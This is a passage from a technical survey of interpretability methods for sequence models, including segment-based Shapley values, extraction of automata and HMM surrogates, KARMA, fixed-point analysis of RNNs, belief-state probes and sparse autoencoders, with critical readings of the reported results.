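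A later test used a version of the State data but counted the relevant variable as important at every time step, not just when the state changed. Dynamask had an area under the ROC curve of 0.93 and integrated gradients had 0.91, while all other methods, including FIT, scored 0.85 or less. Integrated gradients had reached only 0.565 in the original test. Much of this difference probably comes from the definition of importance. FIT is designed to find moments when the prediction shifts, while a mask has to keep whatever the model needs to reproduce all its predictions.

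Dynamask's results can also depend on how researchers calculate the area under the precision-recall curve, because many of its mask values are nearly identical. Leung and colleagues found that Dynamask's area on their State data fell from 0.278 to 0.038 when they calculated it without interpolating between points, while the other methods' results hardly changed.

Dynamask scores entries jointly and doesn't assume that their effects add up. Its replacement values avoid sudden jumps within a variable, but it alters each variable independently of the others. A mask value shows whether an entry helps preserve the prediction, but not whether the entry raises or lowers the output.

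### Groups of variables over segments

GroupSegment-SHAP uses Shapley values again, but derives the units from the data. Kim (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, proposes four steps:

1. Measure the dependence between every pair of variables, including nonlinear dependence, and cluster strongly related variables into groups.
2. For each group, look for times when the distribution of its values changes, and split the series there. Different groups can have different segments.
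3. Treat each group of variables over each of its segments as one unit. Every entry then belongs to exactly one unit.
4. Estimate the units' Shapley values by adding them in random orders, with each variable's average standing in for its missing values.

If the temperature and pressure in a pump rise together during a blockage, a method can score both readings over that period as one unit. It then doesn't have to divide their joint effect between two sensors and several hours.

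Kim tested GroupSegment-SHAP on a bidirectional LSTM with data on human movement, electricity load, heart signals and share prices. The test removed the highest-scoring entries first and measured the area under the curve of increasing prediction error. GroupSegment-SHAP averaged 7.66 over the four datasets, compared with 5.05 for the other SHAP methods, a gain of 52%, although the abstract gives a factor of about 1.7.

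Most of the average appears to come from the electricity dataset. The average of 7.66 implies a total of about 31 across the four datasets, and a separate sensitivity test gives values between 26.5 and 28.9 for electricity alone. The average therefore provides little information about the other three datasets. The test may also favour methods that score whole blocks, because deleting a block removes neighbouring entries that could otherwise substitute for one another.

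The sensitivity test varied the minimum segment length from 4 to 16 steps. The best result came from a minimum of 10 and the worst from 16, a difference of about 8%. With a limit of 50 model runs, an explanation of the electricity model took 0.47 seconds, compared with 2.00 seconds for TimeSHAP.

Statistical groups don't always match the groups a person would choose. In the share-price data, the method put the opening, lowest and closing prices together but left the highest price on its own. Users who already know which sensors belong to the same component may prefer to define the groups themselves.

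The method uses dependence in the data to choose the units, but not to choose the values that replace a missing unit. It replaces a missing temperature segment with a flat average even if the readings on either side are high. Interactions within a unit no longer need separate scores, but the explanation still adds up the effects of different units.

### How segment boundaries change the scores

Suppose a simple pump model outputs 1 if at least two readings are above 50 °C and 0 otherwise. The series again contains four high readings, in hours three to six, and the replacement for a removed reading is 40 °C. The Shapley values depend on how we group the high readings:

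| Units | Scores |
|---|---|
| Each high reading separately | 0.25 each |
| Hour three; hours four to six | 0 and 1 |
| Hours three and four; hours five and six | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Hours three to six together | 1 |

The third reading scores 0.25 when the readings are scored individually, but zero when the other three form a block, because that block is enough to trigger the alarm and the third reading alone is not. If we split the readings into two pairs, either pair is enough to trigger the alarm, so the pairs share the credit. All four results are correct for their units, but an engineer who saw only the second row could wrongly conclude that the model ignores the third hour.

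The problem does not arise when effects add up. Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022), in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*, show that for an autoregressive model, which predicts the next value from a weighted sum of past values, each past value's score is its weight times the difference between the value and its replacement. A segment's score is then the sum of the scores of its values, wherever its boundaries are.

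The HMM with five alarms lies between these cases. The conditional Shapley values of its first three alarms add up to 0.178, and those of the last two to 0.286. If we treat the first three as one unit and the last two as another, the scores become 0.167 and 0.297. The boundary affects the scores here too, but it wouldn't change which alarms appear more important.

In *TSHAP*, Le Nguyen and Ifrim found larger differences in an experiment with a known model. Each series contained two stretches of sine wave, and the model classified it by the sum of their frequencies. They compared three versions of WindowSHAP, an earlier method that scores groups of neighbouring time steps. Similarity to the correct scores, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.909 with sliding windows, 0.802 with equal fixed windows, and 0.534 with windows that the method split repeatedly.

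Their own method, TSHAP, slides a window along the series and treats everything outside it as one other unit. With $x_w$ for the readings inside the window, $x_{\bar w}$ for those outside it and $x'$ for a background series, the window's score is

$$\phi(w)=\tfrac12\Bigl[F(x)-F(x'_w,x_{\bar w})+F(x_w,x'_{\bar w})-F(x')\Bigr]$$

This is the exact Shapley value for two units, and it needs four model outputs. But the scores of different windows don't generally add up to the prediction. For the five alarms, with one-hour windows and skipped updates in place of a background series, the scores sum to 0.571, while the total rise is 0.464.

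A sliding window also gives credit to irrelevant time steps next to relevant ones. TSHAP's precision on the sine-wave data was only 0.486. A second version merges neighbouring high-scoring windows into regions and then scores each region. This raised precision to 0.952 but lowered recall from 0.975 to 0.780.

Neither version was consistently better on real data. On the Coffee dataset, sliding windows scored 0.424 for faithfulness and merged regions scored 0.241. On the Wine dataset, sliding windows scored 0.059, merged regions 0.338 and random attribution 0.154. A weakness of the faithfulness test is that it replaced important readings with zeros. Le Nguyen and Ifrim had themselves found that 42 of 49 classifiers were more than 95% confident when given a series of zeros, so zeros don't reliably stand for missing information.

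### Choosing the unit

The unit should match the decision the explanation is meant to support. A fraud analyst deciding which event to investigate needs scores for events. An engineer deciding whether to replace a sensor needs a score for that sensor over the whole series. WinIT is suited to finding when a change began to affect the prediction. If the order of two events matters, ReX's conditions on position are a better choice, because changing the size of the units won't help.

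The length of the series limits how small the units can be. A day of hourly readings from three sensors has 72 entries. Treating each hour as a unit gives 24 units and about 17 million groups. Splitting each sensor's day into four-hour blocks gives 18 units and about 262,000 groups, which is feasible for a fast model. Villani and colleagues note that KernelSHAP can also fail numerically on long series, because some of its weights become too small for the computer to represent.

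Neighbouring readings that repeat the same information usually belong in one unit. The earlier test for joint effects, which alters a whole run at once, can detect them. The unit should cover the whole run, or at least enough of it that the remaining readings can't supply the missing information.

Units can also be too large. The score for a six-hour block can't show which hour contained the jump, and opposing effects within the block can cancel out. A practical approach is to start with large blocks, split only those that matter, and check whether blocks with low scores contain opposing effects.

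When the data has no natural boundaries, such as work shifts or customer logins, it's worth repeating the calculation with the block boundaries shifted by half a block. If a sensor's score drops from high to near zero, the result depends on the grouping. The engineer should then examine how the model responds to the whole stretch before drawing conclusions about any part of it.

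## Approximating the model with a small state model

All the scores so far describe inputs. Another kind of explanation describes the states a model moves through and what makes it change state. It is still a surrogate, but a small state model instead of a sum.

The latch network for pump alarms shows the difference. Its gradient was almost zero although the alarm decided the output, but a machine with two states, "no alarm so far" and "alarm seen", describes the network completely. The first alarm moves the machine to the second state, and nothing moves it back. If we count a final value above 0.5 as "alarm seen", the machine and the network agree on every series of alarms and silences, of any length.

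### Extracting an automaton with queries and counterexamples

Researchers have tried to extract such machines from trained networks since the 1990s. In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided the range of each number in the hidden state into equal intervals and treated every combination of intervals as a possible state. Their networks had eight hidden numbers. With 50, even two intervals per number would give about $10^{15}$ combinations. Others clustered the hidden states, but they had to choose the number of clusters in advance.

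Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, turned instead to L\*, a learning algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. It builds a deterministic finite automaton, meaning a finite state machine that accepts or rejects each sequence. L\* needs answers to two kinds of query:

- *Membership:* does the network accept this sequence?
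- *Equivalence:* does this automaton match the network on all sequences? If not, on which sequence do they differ?

Running the network on a sequence answers a membership query. L\* uses these answers to group the beginnings of sequences. It assigns two beginnings to the same state if every continuation tried so far gives the same result after both. For the latch, "alarm" and "alarm, silence" share a state because the output stays high whatever follows. Once extending any beginning by one symbol always leads to an existing group, L\* proposes an automaton.

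Equivalence queries are harder, because nobody can run the network on every sequence. Weiss and colleagues build a second, rougher automaton by dividing the space of hidden states into regions, starting with just one. They explore the two automata in parallel, and when the automata conflict, they run the network on the sequences in question. If L\*'s automaton is wrong about one of them, that sequence is a counterexample and L\* revises the automaton. Otherwise, a classifier splits one region in two and the comparison starts again. The process ends when the two automata agree or the time runs out.

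Every counterexample is an input for which the automaton's output differs from the network's, so the method adds states only to correct such differences. But two approximations of the network can match each other even when both are wrong. In one of 54 additional experiments, the method stopped at a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

| What the network learned | Extracted automaton | Agreement with the network |
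|---|---|---|
| Seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages | Correct for all seven, with at most 5 states | Almost complete |
| Nine random machines with 10 states and 3 symbols | 10 or 11 states in eight cases, 155 in one | About 99.9% on sequences of 1,000 symbols |
| Balanced parentheses | Correct up to a nesting depth of 8 | 99.98% on the training data |
| Simple email addresses | 134 states when time ran out | Accuracy on the training data close to random |

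One of the Tomita grammars requires even numbers of both zeros and ones, so it is closely related to the parity machine that additive scores couldn't describe. Extraction took less than two seconds. The result for the random machines is also strong, because the sequences of 1,000 symbols were far longer than the sequences of at most 28 that Weiss and colleagues had used to check the networks' training. On the same networks, Omlin and Giles's method often produced more than 60,000 states and still hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

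No finite automaton can handle parentheses nested to unlimited depth, so an extracted automaton can only be correct up to some depth. Most counterexamples raised that depth by one. When the researchers looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead of with their own search method, the automata reached depths of only 2 and 3. Their method also found an unbalanced string that one network wrongly accepted, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

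The email network had perfect accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search soon found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The automaton then kept growing without becoming accurate. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton can represent what this network learned. Even a failed extraction can therefore reveal a problem that doesn't show up in test accuracy.

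*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a simpler extraction procedure to study how networks learn parity. It treats the hidden vector after each sequence as a state and merges vectors that can no longer be told apart after any next symbol. Sensor readings such as temperature can take too many values for each to be its own symbol. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) presents a method for very large or infinite sets of symbols that learns from recorded runs of the network instead of queries.

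### Weighted automata for numerical outputs

An automaton that only accepts or rejects sequences can't reproduce a probability. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2019) therefore extracts weighted automata, which compute a number by multiplying one matrix per symbol. Its version of L\* records the network's numerical output for each beginning of a sequence combined with each continuation. A beginning needs no new state if its row of outputs is approximately a weighted sum of existing rows.

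The search for counterexamples uses a regression that predicts the automaton's state vector from the network's hidden state, which lets it skip regions it has already checked enough. The search stops when it finds no string on which the outputs differ by at least 0.05, or when its best remaining candidate has more than 20 symbols.

Okudono and colleagues trained LSTMs to imitate random weighted automata with 10 to 20 states, then extracted new automata from the LSTMs. In the main experiment, one version of the extraction method had a mean squared error of about 0.00044, or a typical error of 0.02 on outputs between 0 and 1. The extracted automata also ran about 1,300 times faster than the LSTMs. The training and test strings had at most 20 symbols, so these results don't show whether the automata match the LSTMs as closely on longer strings.

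In a second experiment, the training strings never returned to a symbol after leaving it, so "aabccc" could occur but "aaba" could not. Here a narrow search gave more accurate automata than a wider one. Okudono and colleagues think the wider search fitted the automaton to the network's erratic behaviour on strings that never occur. An engineer may still want the surrogate to reproduce that behaviour if a broken sensor could produce such strings.

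Exact interventional Shapley values are also feasible to compute for a weighted automaton, but generally not for an RNN. These values explain the surrogate, but they can be close to the network's. If the surrogate's and network's outputs differ by at most $\epsilon$ on every sequence, their Shapley values differ by at most $2\epsilon$, because each value is an average of differences between two outputs of the same model. The $\epsilon$ bound must also hold on the unrealistic sequences that the replacement rule creates, which a small average error on normal data doesn't guarantee.

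Exact learning is too slow for natural language, which has thousands of words. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, found that faster methods lose precision because many transitions never appear in the data. Their method fills in the missing transitions, which improves precision, but those transitions are guessed by a rule.

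### Combining an LSTM with a hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model can imitate an LSTM, support it or replace it. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016) tried the first two in an early study, *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, where the task was to predict the next character in a text.

An HMM with 20 states, fitted to the LSTM's hidden vectors in order to imitate it, had an average log-likelihood of −2.74 per character on Shakespeare's text. An HMM with 20 states fitted directly to the text reached −2.50. Values closer to zero are better, and these correspond to typical probabilities of 6.5% and 8.2% for the correct character. These figures measure how well each HMM predicts Shakespeare's text. To judge the first HMM as an explanation of the LSTM, we would also need to know how often the two agree, which the figures don't measure.

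In the second approach, they trained an HMM on the text and passed its filtered state probabilities to the output layer of a small LSTM, which then only had to fill the gaps in the HMM's predictions. On Linux kernel source code, adding a 10-state HMM improved a 5-unit LSTM from −2.54 to −2.33, but improved a 20-unit LSTM only from −1.88 to −1.87. Some HMM states corresponded to indentation or punctuation. However, the hybrid is a new model, and its LSTM part still needs an explanation.

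The November 2016 version of the paper adds results on predicting heartbeats. On recordings from several intensive-care patients, the best HMM, LSTM and hybrid all scored −0.54. For a single patient, the best HMM scored −0.34 and the best of the others −0.33. These scores are so close that an engineer could use the HMM and have no LSTM to explain, though Krakovna and Doshi-Velez don't draw this conclusion.

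*State Graph based Explanation Approach for Black-box Time Series Model* (Huang, Li and colleagues) uses an HMM to explain single predictions. The method cuts a series into short segments and clusters similar segments into states such as "rising" or "steady". It then swaps segments, runs the LSTM on the altered series, and fits an HMM to the results. The transition graph shows which changes of state matter for the prediction.

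On 20 datasets, swapping the two states that the method ranked highest changed the LSTM's prediction in 79.9% of cases. Removing the segments that an existing attribution method ranked highest changed 60.4%, and swapping two random states changed only about 12%. The method finds sensitive places in a series, but a swap can create sudden jumps at the edges of the segments, and the test doesn't measure whether the HMM predicts the LSTM's output.

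### KARMA: a table of recent histories

*Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* (Tunyi, June 2026) presents KARMA as an alternative to methods that treat time steps as independent. KARMA approximates a forecasting model with a Markov chain of order $K$, stored as a table of recent histories. In this chain, the next value depends only on the last $K$ time steps. Those steps serve as the state, so the chain has no hidden state.

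KARMA first looks for the shortest history that nearly preserves the model's forecasts. It keeps the last $K$ steps of each input window, replaces the older steps with a baseline $b$, and measures the average change in the forecast:

$$\Delta(K,b)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|F(\text{full window}_i)-F(b,\ \text{last }K\text{ steps}_i)\bigr|$$

It chooses the smallest $K$ for which some baseline brings this average below a tolerance. It also sorts each variable's values into a few bins, such as low, medium and high, so a history becomes a list of bins.

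For every history $h$ in the data, KARMA then estimates $T(s\mid h)$, the probability that the model's forecast falls into bin $s$. By default it draws past windows whose last $K$ steps match the history, replaces the older steps with the baseline, runs the model, and counts the forecasts in each bin. It builds a separate table of these probabilities for each forecast variable. When a history is rare, a decision tree can pool it with similar ones.

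The influence of one variable at one time lag on a forecast variable is

$$\rho=\sum_h\pi(h)\;\frac12\sum_s\Bigl|T(s\mid h)-\frac1N\sum_{x=1}^{N}T(s\mid h^{x})\Bigr|$$

where $\pi(h)$ is the share of the data with history $h$, $N$ is the number of bins, and $h^x$ is the same history with the bin in question changed to $x$. Suppose a pump model forecasts a high temperature with probability 0.9 after a high reading and 0.1 after a low one. Averaging over both bins gives 0.5, which is 0.4 away from either forecast, so the influence is 0.4.

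KARMA adds up these influences to rank variables and shows how each variable's influence changes with lag. It also lists histories with unusual forecasts, shows the effect of setting a bin to a particular value, and flags histories with too few model runs. The table can contain interactions because each complete history has its own forecast, but the rankings don't show them because they give only one number per variable, or per variable and lag.

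### How KARMA compares with TimeSHAP

Tunyi first tested KARMA on simulated systems in which each forecast is a weighted sum of past values. The table shows how well each method's ranking of variables and lags matched the ranking by the true weights. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Variables | Lags | TimeSHAP | WinIT | KARMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
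| 4 | 3 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

KARMA beat TimeSHAP on the three larger systems, but taking the gradient, a much simpler method, would have beaten both because the gradient of a weighted sum is exactly its weights. Tunyi left integrated gradients out of this test for that reason.

The second test used three real datasets, each with a GRU, an LSTM and a TCN. For each method, it replaced the top-ranked quarter of time steps with values predicted from the preceding steps and measured the change in the forecast. KARMA scored higher than TimeSHAP for all three TCNs. For the six recurrent networks, it scored higher once, tied twice and scored lower three times. The evidence that KARMA improves on TimeSHAP is therefore weakest for the models that carry a hidden state. None of these tests measures how often the finished table gives the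 same forecast as the model.

### Testing KARMA's guarantees on air-quality data

Tunyi's main example is a TCN that forecasts 11 weather and pollution variables in Beijing from windows of 24 time steps. KARMA selected a history of four steps, with an average discrepancy of 0.046, within the tolerance of 0.049. The dew point ranked as the most important variable, and most influence came from the latest step. Importance is summed over the forecasts of all 11 variables, so the dew point may not matter most for the pollution forecast.

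The paper calls the attributions for all older steps "certified-zero" and says the model is provably insensitive to those steps. The calculation doesn't support this, because the tolerance applies to an average. Suppose an alarm from ten hours ago changes a pump model's output from 0 to 1 in 2% of windows, and older readings have no effect otherwise. The average discrepancy is 0.02, well below 0.049, so KARMA would assign zero to the alarm even in the windows where it determines the output. Checking the largest discrepancies as well as the average would reveal such cases.

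The size of the table is another problem. With 11 variables, three bins and four steps, there are $3^{44}$ (about $10^{21}$) possible histories, but five years of hourly data contain fewer than 44,000 windows. KARMA therefore considers only histories that occur in the data. But the influence formula also needs forecasts for altered histories, and each history has 88 neighbours that differ from it in one bin. Many of these will be missing from the data, since the weather rarely jumps from one bin to another and straight back. The default estimator then has no matching windows to draw from, so KARMA has to extrapolate.

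Changing one bin and leaving its neighbours alone also ignores the dependence between time steps, the fault Tunyi criticizes in SHAP. There is a proof that KARMA correctly identifies which influences are real, but it assumes that all the altered histories were observed.

Even with this assumption, the proof guarantees only that each decision is correct with probability "at least 1/2", no better than a coin toss. It also requires the error bound for the estimated probabilities to stay below a quarter of the threshold for keeping an influence. In the Beijing example, that limit is 0.00625, but the default estimator's bound includes the average discrepancy of 0.046. Tunyi points out that the condition is stricter than necessary and that KARMA recovered the right structure in simulations that violated it, but those results don't guarantee that it will do so in other cases.

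### Whether people can understand the state model

Extraction assumes that people can understand an automaton or HMM more easily than a network. Marzouk and de la Higuera note that the literature has no formal argument for this for weighted automata. How easy a model is to understand depends heavily on its size. Two facts describe nearly everything about the two-state pump HMM: a fault lasts ten hours on average, and an alarm is four times as likely during a fault as during normal operation. An HMM with ten states has 100 transition probabilities.

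Weighted automata can be even harder to read, because their weights needn't be probabilities and may be negative. In one of Okudono and colleagues' experiments, the extracted automata had 15 symbols and an average of 38 states, or about 22,000 transition weights. A two-layer LSTM with 50 units per layer and the same number of input symbols has about 33,000 weights. An automaton of this size is useful for calculation but too large for a person to read.

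Summaries in words are one possible remedy. In *Fuzzy Linguistic Summaries for Hidden Markov Models*, Kaczmarek-Majer, Baczyński and colleagues generate sentences from a template with a quantity, a range of observations and a level of accuracy. The ranges come from the HMM's estimated means and spreads. Each sentence gets a degree of truth and a degree of support, which is the share of observations it covers.

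They tested this on 150 simulated observations with two states, one of which had an estimated mean of 1.1. One sentence, with a truth value of 1 and a support of 0.53, stated that the HMM usually identifies the state correctly for observations around 1.1. The sentences for observations below and above 1.1 made the same claim, also with a truth value of 1. Together, the sentences show that the HMM is accurate but not how it reaches its conclusions. Kaczmarek-Majer and colleagues left the transition probabilities, which make the HMM a sequence model, to future work and didn't test whether the sentences help people.

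### Balancing size against agreement

A surrogate with more states can match the network more closely but is harder to read. One practical way to choose the number of states is to add them until agreement with the network on new sequences stops improving, then check whether a person can still follow the result. Errors that follow a pattern are easier to tolerate than scattered ones. The automaton for balanced parentheses is still useful, for example, because anyone can see that it stops working beyond a certain nesting depth.

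A single agreement figure can be misleading. Only about 4% of random 100-symbol strings from the alphabet of the parentheses test have balanced parentheses. A surrogate that rejects everything would therefore agree with an accurate network about 96% of the time. Measuring agreement separately for accepted and rejected sequences avoids this problem.

Agreement can also fall with sequence length. If a surrogate makes a wrong transition with probability 0.1% at each step and never recovers, it matches the model throughout 99% of sequences with 10 steps but only 37% of those with 1,000. The test should therefore include sequences at least as long as those the model will process in use, with a separate result for each length.

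Testing on random sequences reveals little about rare ones. Even if 1,000 random sequences show no disagreement, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. For unusual inputs, a targeted search like that of Weiss and colleagues is more informative. Its results should be reported separately for sequences that the real process can produce and those it can't, because a surrogate may fit one group well and the other badly. If agreement on realistic sequences is poor for every surrogate small enough to read, a small state model is the wrong explanation for that network.

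## Reading the network's hidden state directly

A surrogate can match a network's outputs while computing them in a completely different way. To learn how the network itself computes them, researchers have to examine its hidden state. They usually treat the whole state vector as a point in space and study how it moves.

### Fixed points and slow directions

A fixed point is a state that the network's update leaves unchanged. While the sensor is silent, the latch network for pump alarms, $h_t=\sigma(10h_{t-1}+10x_t-5)$, has fixed points at 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993. At the two outer points, the derivative of the update is 0.07, so a small deviation shrinks to 7% of its size in one step. At 0.5 the derivative is 2.5, so a deviation grows until the state ends up at one of the outer points. The outer points are the latch's two memories, "no alarm so far" and "alarm seen", and 0.5 is the threshold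 between them. The shrinking makes the memory reliable, but it also makes the gradient almost zero.

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, developed a way to do this for networks with hundreds of units. For a network with the update $h_t=f(h_{t-1},x_t)$, it amounts to minimising

$$q(h)=\tfrac12\,\|f(h,0)-h\|^2$$

which measures how far one update without input moves the state. The search starts from many states that the network visits while it performs its task. If $q$ reaches zero, the search has found a fixed point. If $q$ is tiny but not zero, it has found a slow point, which can serve the same purpose as long as the state hardly drifts in the time that the task takes.

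Near a fixed or slow point $h^*$, the update is approximately linear:

$$h_t-h^*\approx J_{\text{rec}}\,(h_{t-1}-h^*)+J_{\text{inp}}\,x_t$$

The matrices $J_{\text{rec}}$ and $J_{\text{inp}}$ contain the derivatives of the update with respect to the previous state and the input. Each step multiplies a deviation along an eigenvector of $J_{\text{rec}}$ by the eigenvalue $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.999, the deviation takes about 1,000 steps to fall to 37% of its original size. A network can keep a running quantity, such as a count, along directions with $\lambda$ close to 1.

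In one test, a network with 1,000 units had to remember three bits, each of which an input pulse could set to +1 or −1. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Most of the others were stable in every direction except one, and Sussillo and Barak suspected that the network passed near them when it switched between memories. To check, they increased the size of an input pulse step by step. The state came closer to one of these points with each step, until the pulse was large enough to move it to the new memory. Two other fixed points had no obvious function.

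A second network had to output the average of the last two input pulses, which requires storing two numbers that can take any value. Its slow points formed a two-dimensional sheet, with one position for each pair of numbers. Sussillo and Barak point out that they deliberately chose simple tasks and that the method might not help with more complicated ones.

### A running total along a line

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a real task, classifying reviews as positive or negative. They trained four kinds of recurrent network on three datasets. Their main example is an LSTM that reads Yelp reviews.

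They found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay close to a line. Without input, the state settled near this line within a few steps and then barely moved. The slowest direction kept information for around 1,000 words and the next two for around 100, while the average review had about 175 words. In the linear approximation, a word $x$ changes the state $k$ words later by

$$\lambda^k\,r\,\bigl(\ell^\top J_{\text{inp}}\,x\bigr)$$

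along the slowest direction. The vector $r$ is that direction, and $\ell$ determines how much of the word's immediate effect goes into it. Positive words gave the term in brackets one sign, negative words gave it the other, and neutral words gave values near zero. The direction $r$ pointed along the line of fixed points, as did the network's output weights.

The position on the line is therefore a running total of positive and negative words, and the output depends on that total. Since $\lambda$ is almost 1, a word adds about the same amount wherever it occurs, so a score for each word would describe most of what this network does.

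The linear approximation predicted the next state with an error of about 10%. The errors accumulated over many steps, and a linearised LSTM classified whole reviews much less accurately than the original. The approximation is good evidence for how single words change the state, but it can't replace the network.

The task also favoured a simple mechanism. On the IMDB film reviews, a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, reached 88.53%, better than all four recurrent networks. On Yelp it reached 93.37%, against 95.05% for the LSTM. A network trained on a task that depends more on word order may work differently. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), in a network that sorts texts into $N$ classes, the line becomes a simplex with $N-1$ dimensions, such as a triangle for three classes.

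### Negation and context

A running total can't account for phrases such as "not bad", in which one word changes the effect of another. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) reports that shuffling the words of each Yelp review lowered the accuracy of its best network, a GRU, by about 4%, to near the level of a bag-of-words model. The network was therefore using word order in some way that the first study had missed.

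They found that words such as "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line, where the next word has a different effect than it would on the line. The state returns to the line within five to ten words, so the effect of "not" wears off. To find such words, they calculated how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed $J_{\text{inp}}$, the network's sensitivity to the next word. The words they found included "never" and "definitely", but also less obvious ones such as "two" and "poisoning".

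Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in these sideways displacements. Neither appears in the usual two-dimensional plot of the hidden state, which keeps only the directions in which the state varies most. Such a plot can therefore omit directions that determine the output, even though the state rarely moves along them.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then tested whether the network depends on these directions. At every step, they removed the part of the state in a three-dimensional space of sideways displacements. Accuracy fell about as much as when they shuffled the words. Removing three random directions had a negligible effect. In an example review, the network no longer applied the negation in "not awesome", but its running total still worked. This is stronger evidence than the geometry alone, because it shows how the output changes without the mechanism.

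The same method revealed a bias toward the beginning of a review. The network's initial state lies off the line, where it acts like the word "extremely", so the first few words count for more. Removing this displacement lowered accuracy by only 0.17%, or 68 test reviews, but removing two random directions did not lower it at all.

They also added the mechanism to a bag-of-words model by letting certain words temporarily change the weights of the words after them. Together with similar adjustments for the start and end of a review, this raised accuracy from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%. The extended model learned its own weights from the reviews, so its accuracy shows that the mechanism is sufficient for the task. The evidence that the GRU relies on it comes from the removal test.

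Fixed-point analysis has limits that matter for other networks. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) objects that researchers choose the threshold for a slow point subjectively and that a linear approximation holds only locally, so it can't describe a transition from one fixed point to another. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) identifies a gap in the mathematical justification. The theorem guaranteeing that the linear approximation behaves like the network near a fixed point applies only to hyperbolic fixed points, where no $\lambda$ has a size of exactly 1. The points on a perfect line of fixed points don't meet this condition. The paper adds that this hasn't caused major problems in practice and proposes an alternative that switches between several linear approximations as the state moves.

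### Decoding state probabilities from recurrent networks

Fixed points show how a network stores something, but researchers still have to work out what the stored quantity means. If the data come from a known HMM, they have a candidate in advance: the filtered probabilities of the hidden states, which this literature calls belief states. They train a network to predict the next symbol, run the exact filter on the same sequences, and fit a linear probe

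$$\hat p_t=W h_t+b$$

from the network's activations to the filter's probabilities $p_t$. If the probe is accurate on new sequences, the activations contain the belief state in a simple form.

There is a good reason to expect this. Using the HMM's matrices, with one matrix $M_y$ for each symbol $y$, the probability of any future sequence is

$$P(y_{t+1},\dots,y_{t+L}\mid y_1,\dots,y_t)=p_t^\top M_{y_{t+1}}\cdots M_{y_{t+L}}\mathbf 1$$

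where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The past affects the future only through $p_t$, so a network that predicts well needs some equivalent of it.

For the pump with alarms, the next reading is an alarm with probability $0.26+0.48\,p$, where $p$ is the current probability of a fault. We can calculate $p$ from the network's prediction, so a successful probe would show little more than that the network predicts well. The test is more informative when two belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones.

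Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, ran the test on LSTMs. Their first process, Mess3, is an HMM with three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle. The points form a fractal pattern. A linear map plus a constant from the trained LSTM's activations reproduced this pattern. The error was high for networks with random weights, so the pattern came from training and not from the architecture.

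No HMM with finitely many states can generate their other two processes. A generalised HMM can still describe them with a few numbers, which need not be probabilities. Generalised HMMs are nearly equivalent to weighted automata. The LSTM's activations again matched the states of the smallest such model, even though the LSTM was trained only to predict the next symbol.

A recurrent network may keep only part of the belief state if its task requires no more. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) used reinforcement learning to train RNNs to choose actions from partial observations. During training, the hidden state came to contain more information about variables that mattered for choosing well and less about variables that didn't. The study measured mutual information, which detects any statistical relationship, so it doesn't show that a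 linear probe could read these beliefs. The results still suggest that a failed probe isn't always a sign of a poor network. For example, an RNN that only has to trigger a shutdown might not record which of two faults occurred if both require one.

### The same test on transformers

A transformer doesn't pass a state from one time step to the next. At each position it can access all the earlier symbols, so results for transformers don't automatically apply to RNNs, although the transformer experiments do include more controls.

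*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) found the triangular pattern of Mess3 in the vector that each layer of a small transformer reads and adds to. The pattern emerged gradually during training. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives the general argument that prediction requires belief states, in the form of the matrix product above.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested an existing language model, Qwen3.5-9B, that had not been trained on these HMMs. The prompt contained only a sequence of symbols from an HMM, yet linear probes could recover the belief states. To test two simpler explanations, the study compared the activations with beliefs calculated from the last few symbols and with the true next-symbol probabilities. The activations contained more than the former, and they predicted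 the belief state better than the latter for every process except Mess3. The exception matters for the earlier studies because success on Mess3 alone can't rule out that a network represents only its next prediction.

A probe fitted to one version of an HMM worked well on sequences from a similar version but poorly on a dissimilar one. An engineer therefore can't assume that a probe fitted on simulated pumps will work on a real one. The true HMM of a real pump is also unknown, so an inaccurate probe could mean either that the network lacks the belief state or that the engineer's HMM is wrong.

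### Learned features and sparse autoencoders

Probes require a guess about what the network represents. A sparse autoencoder looks for patterns in the activations without one. In its basic form, it turns an activation vector $a$ into a longer list of features $c$ and then tries to rebuild $a$ from them:

$$c=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1a+b_1),\qquad \hat a=W_2c+b_2$$

Training minimises the error $\|a-\hat a\|^2$ plus a penalty for using many features at once, so only a few features are active for any input. This makes each one more likely to correspond to a recognisable pattern.

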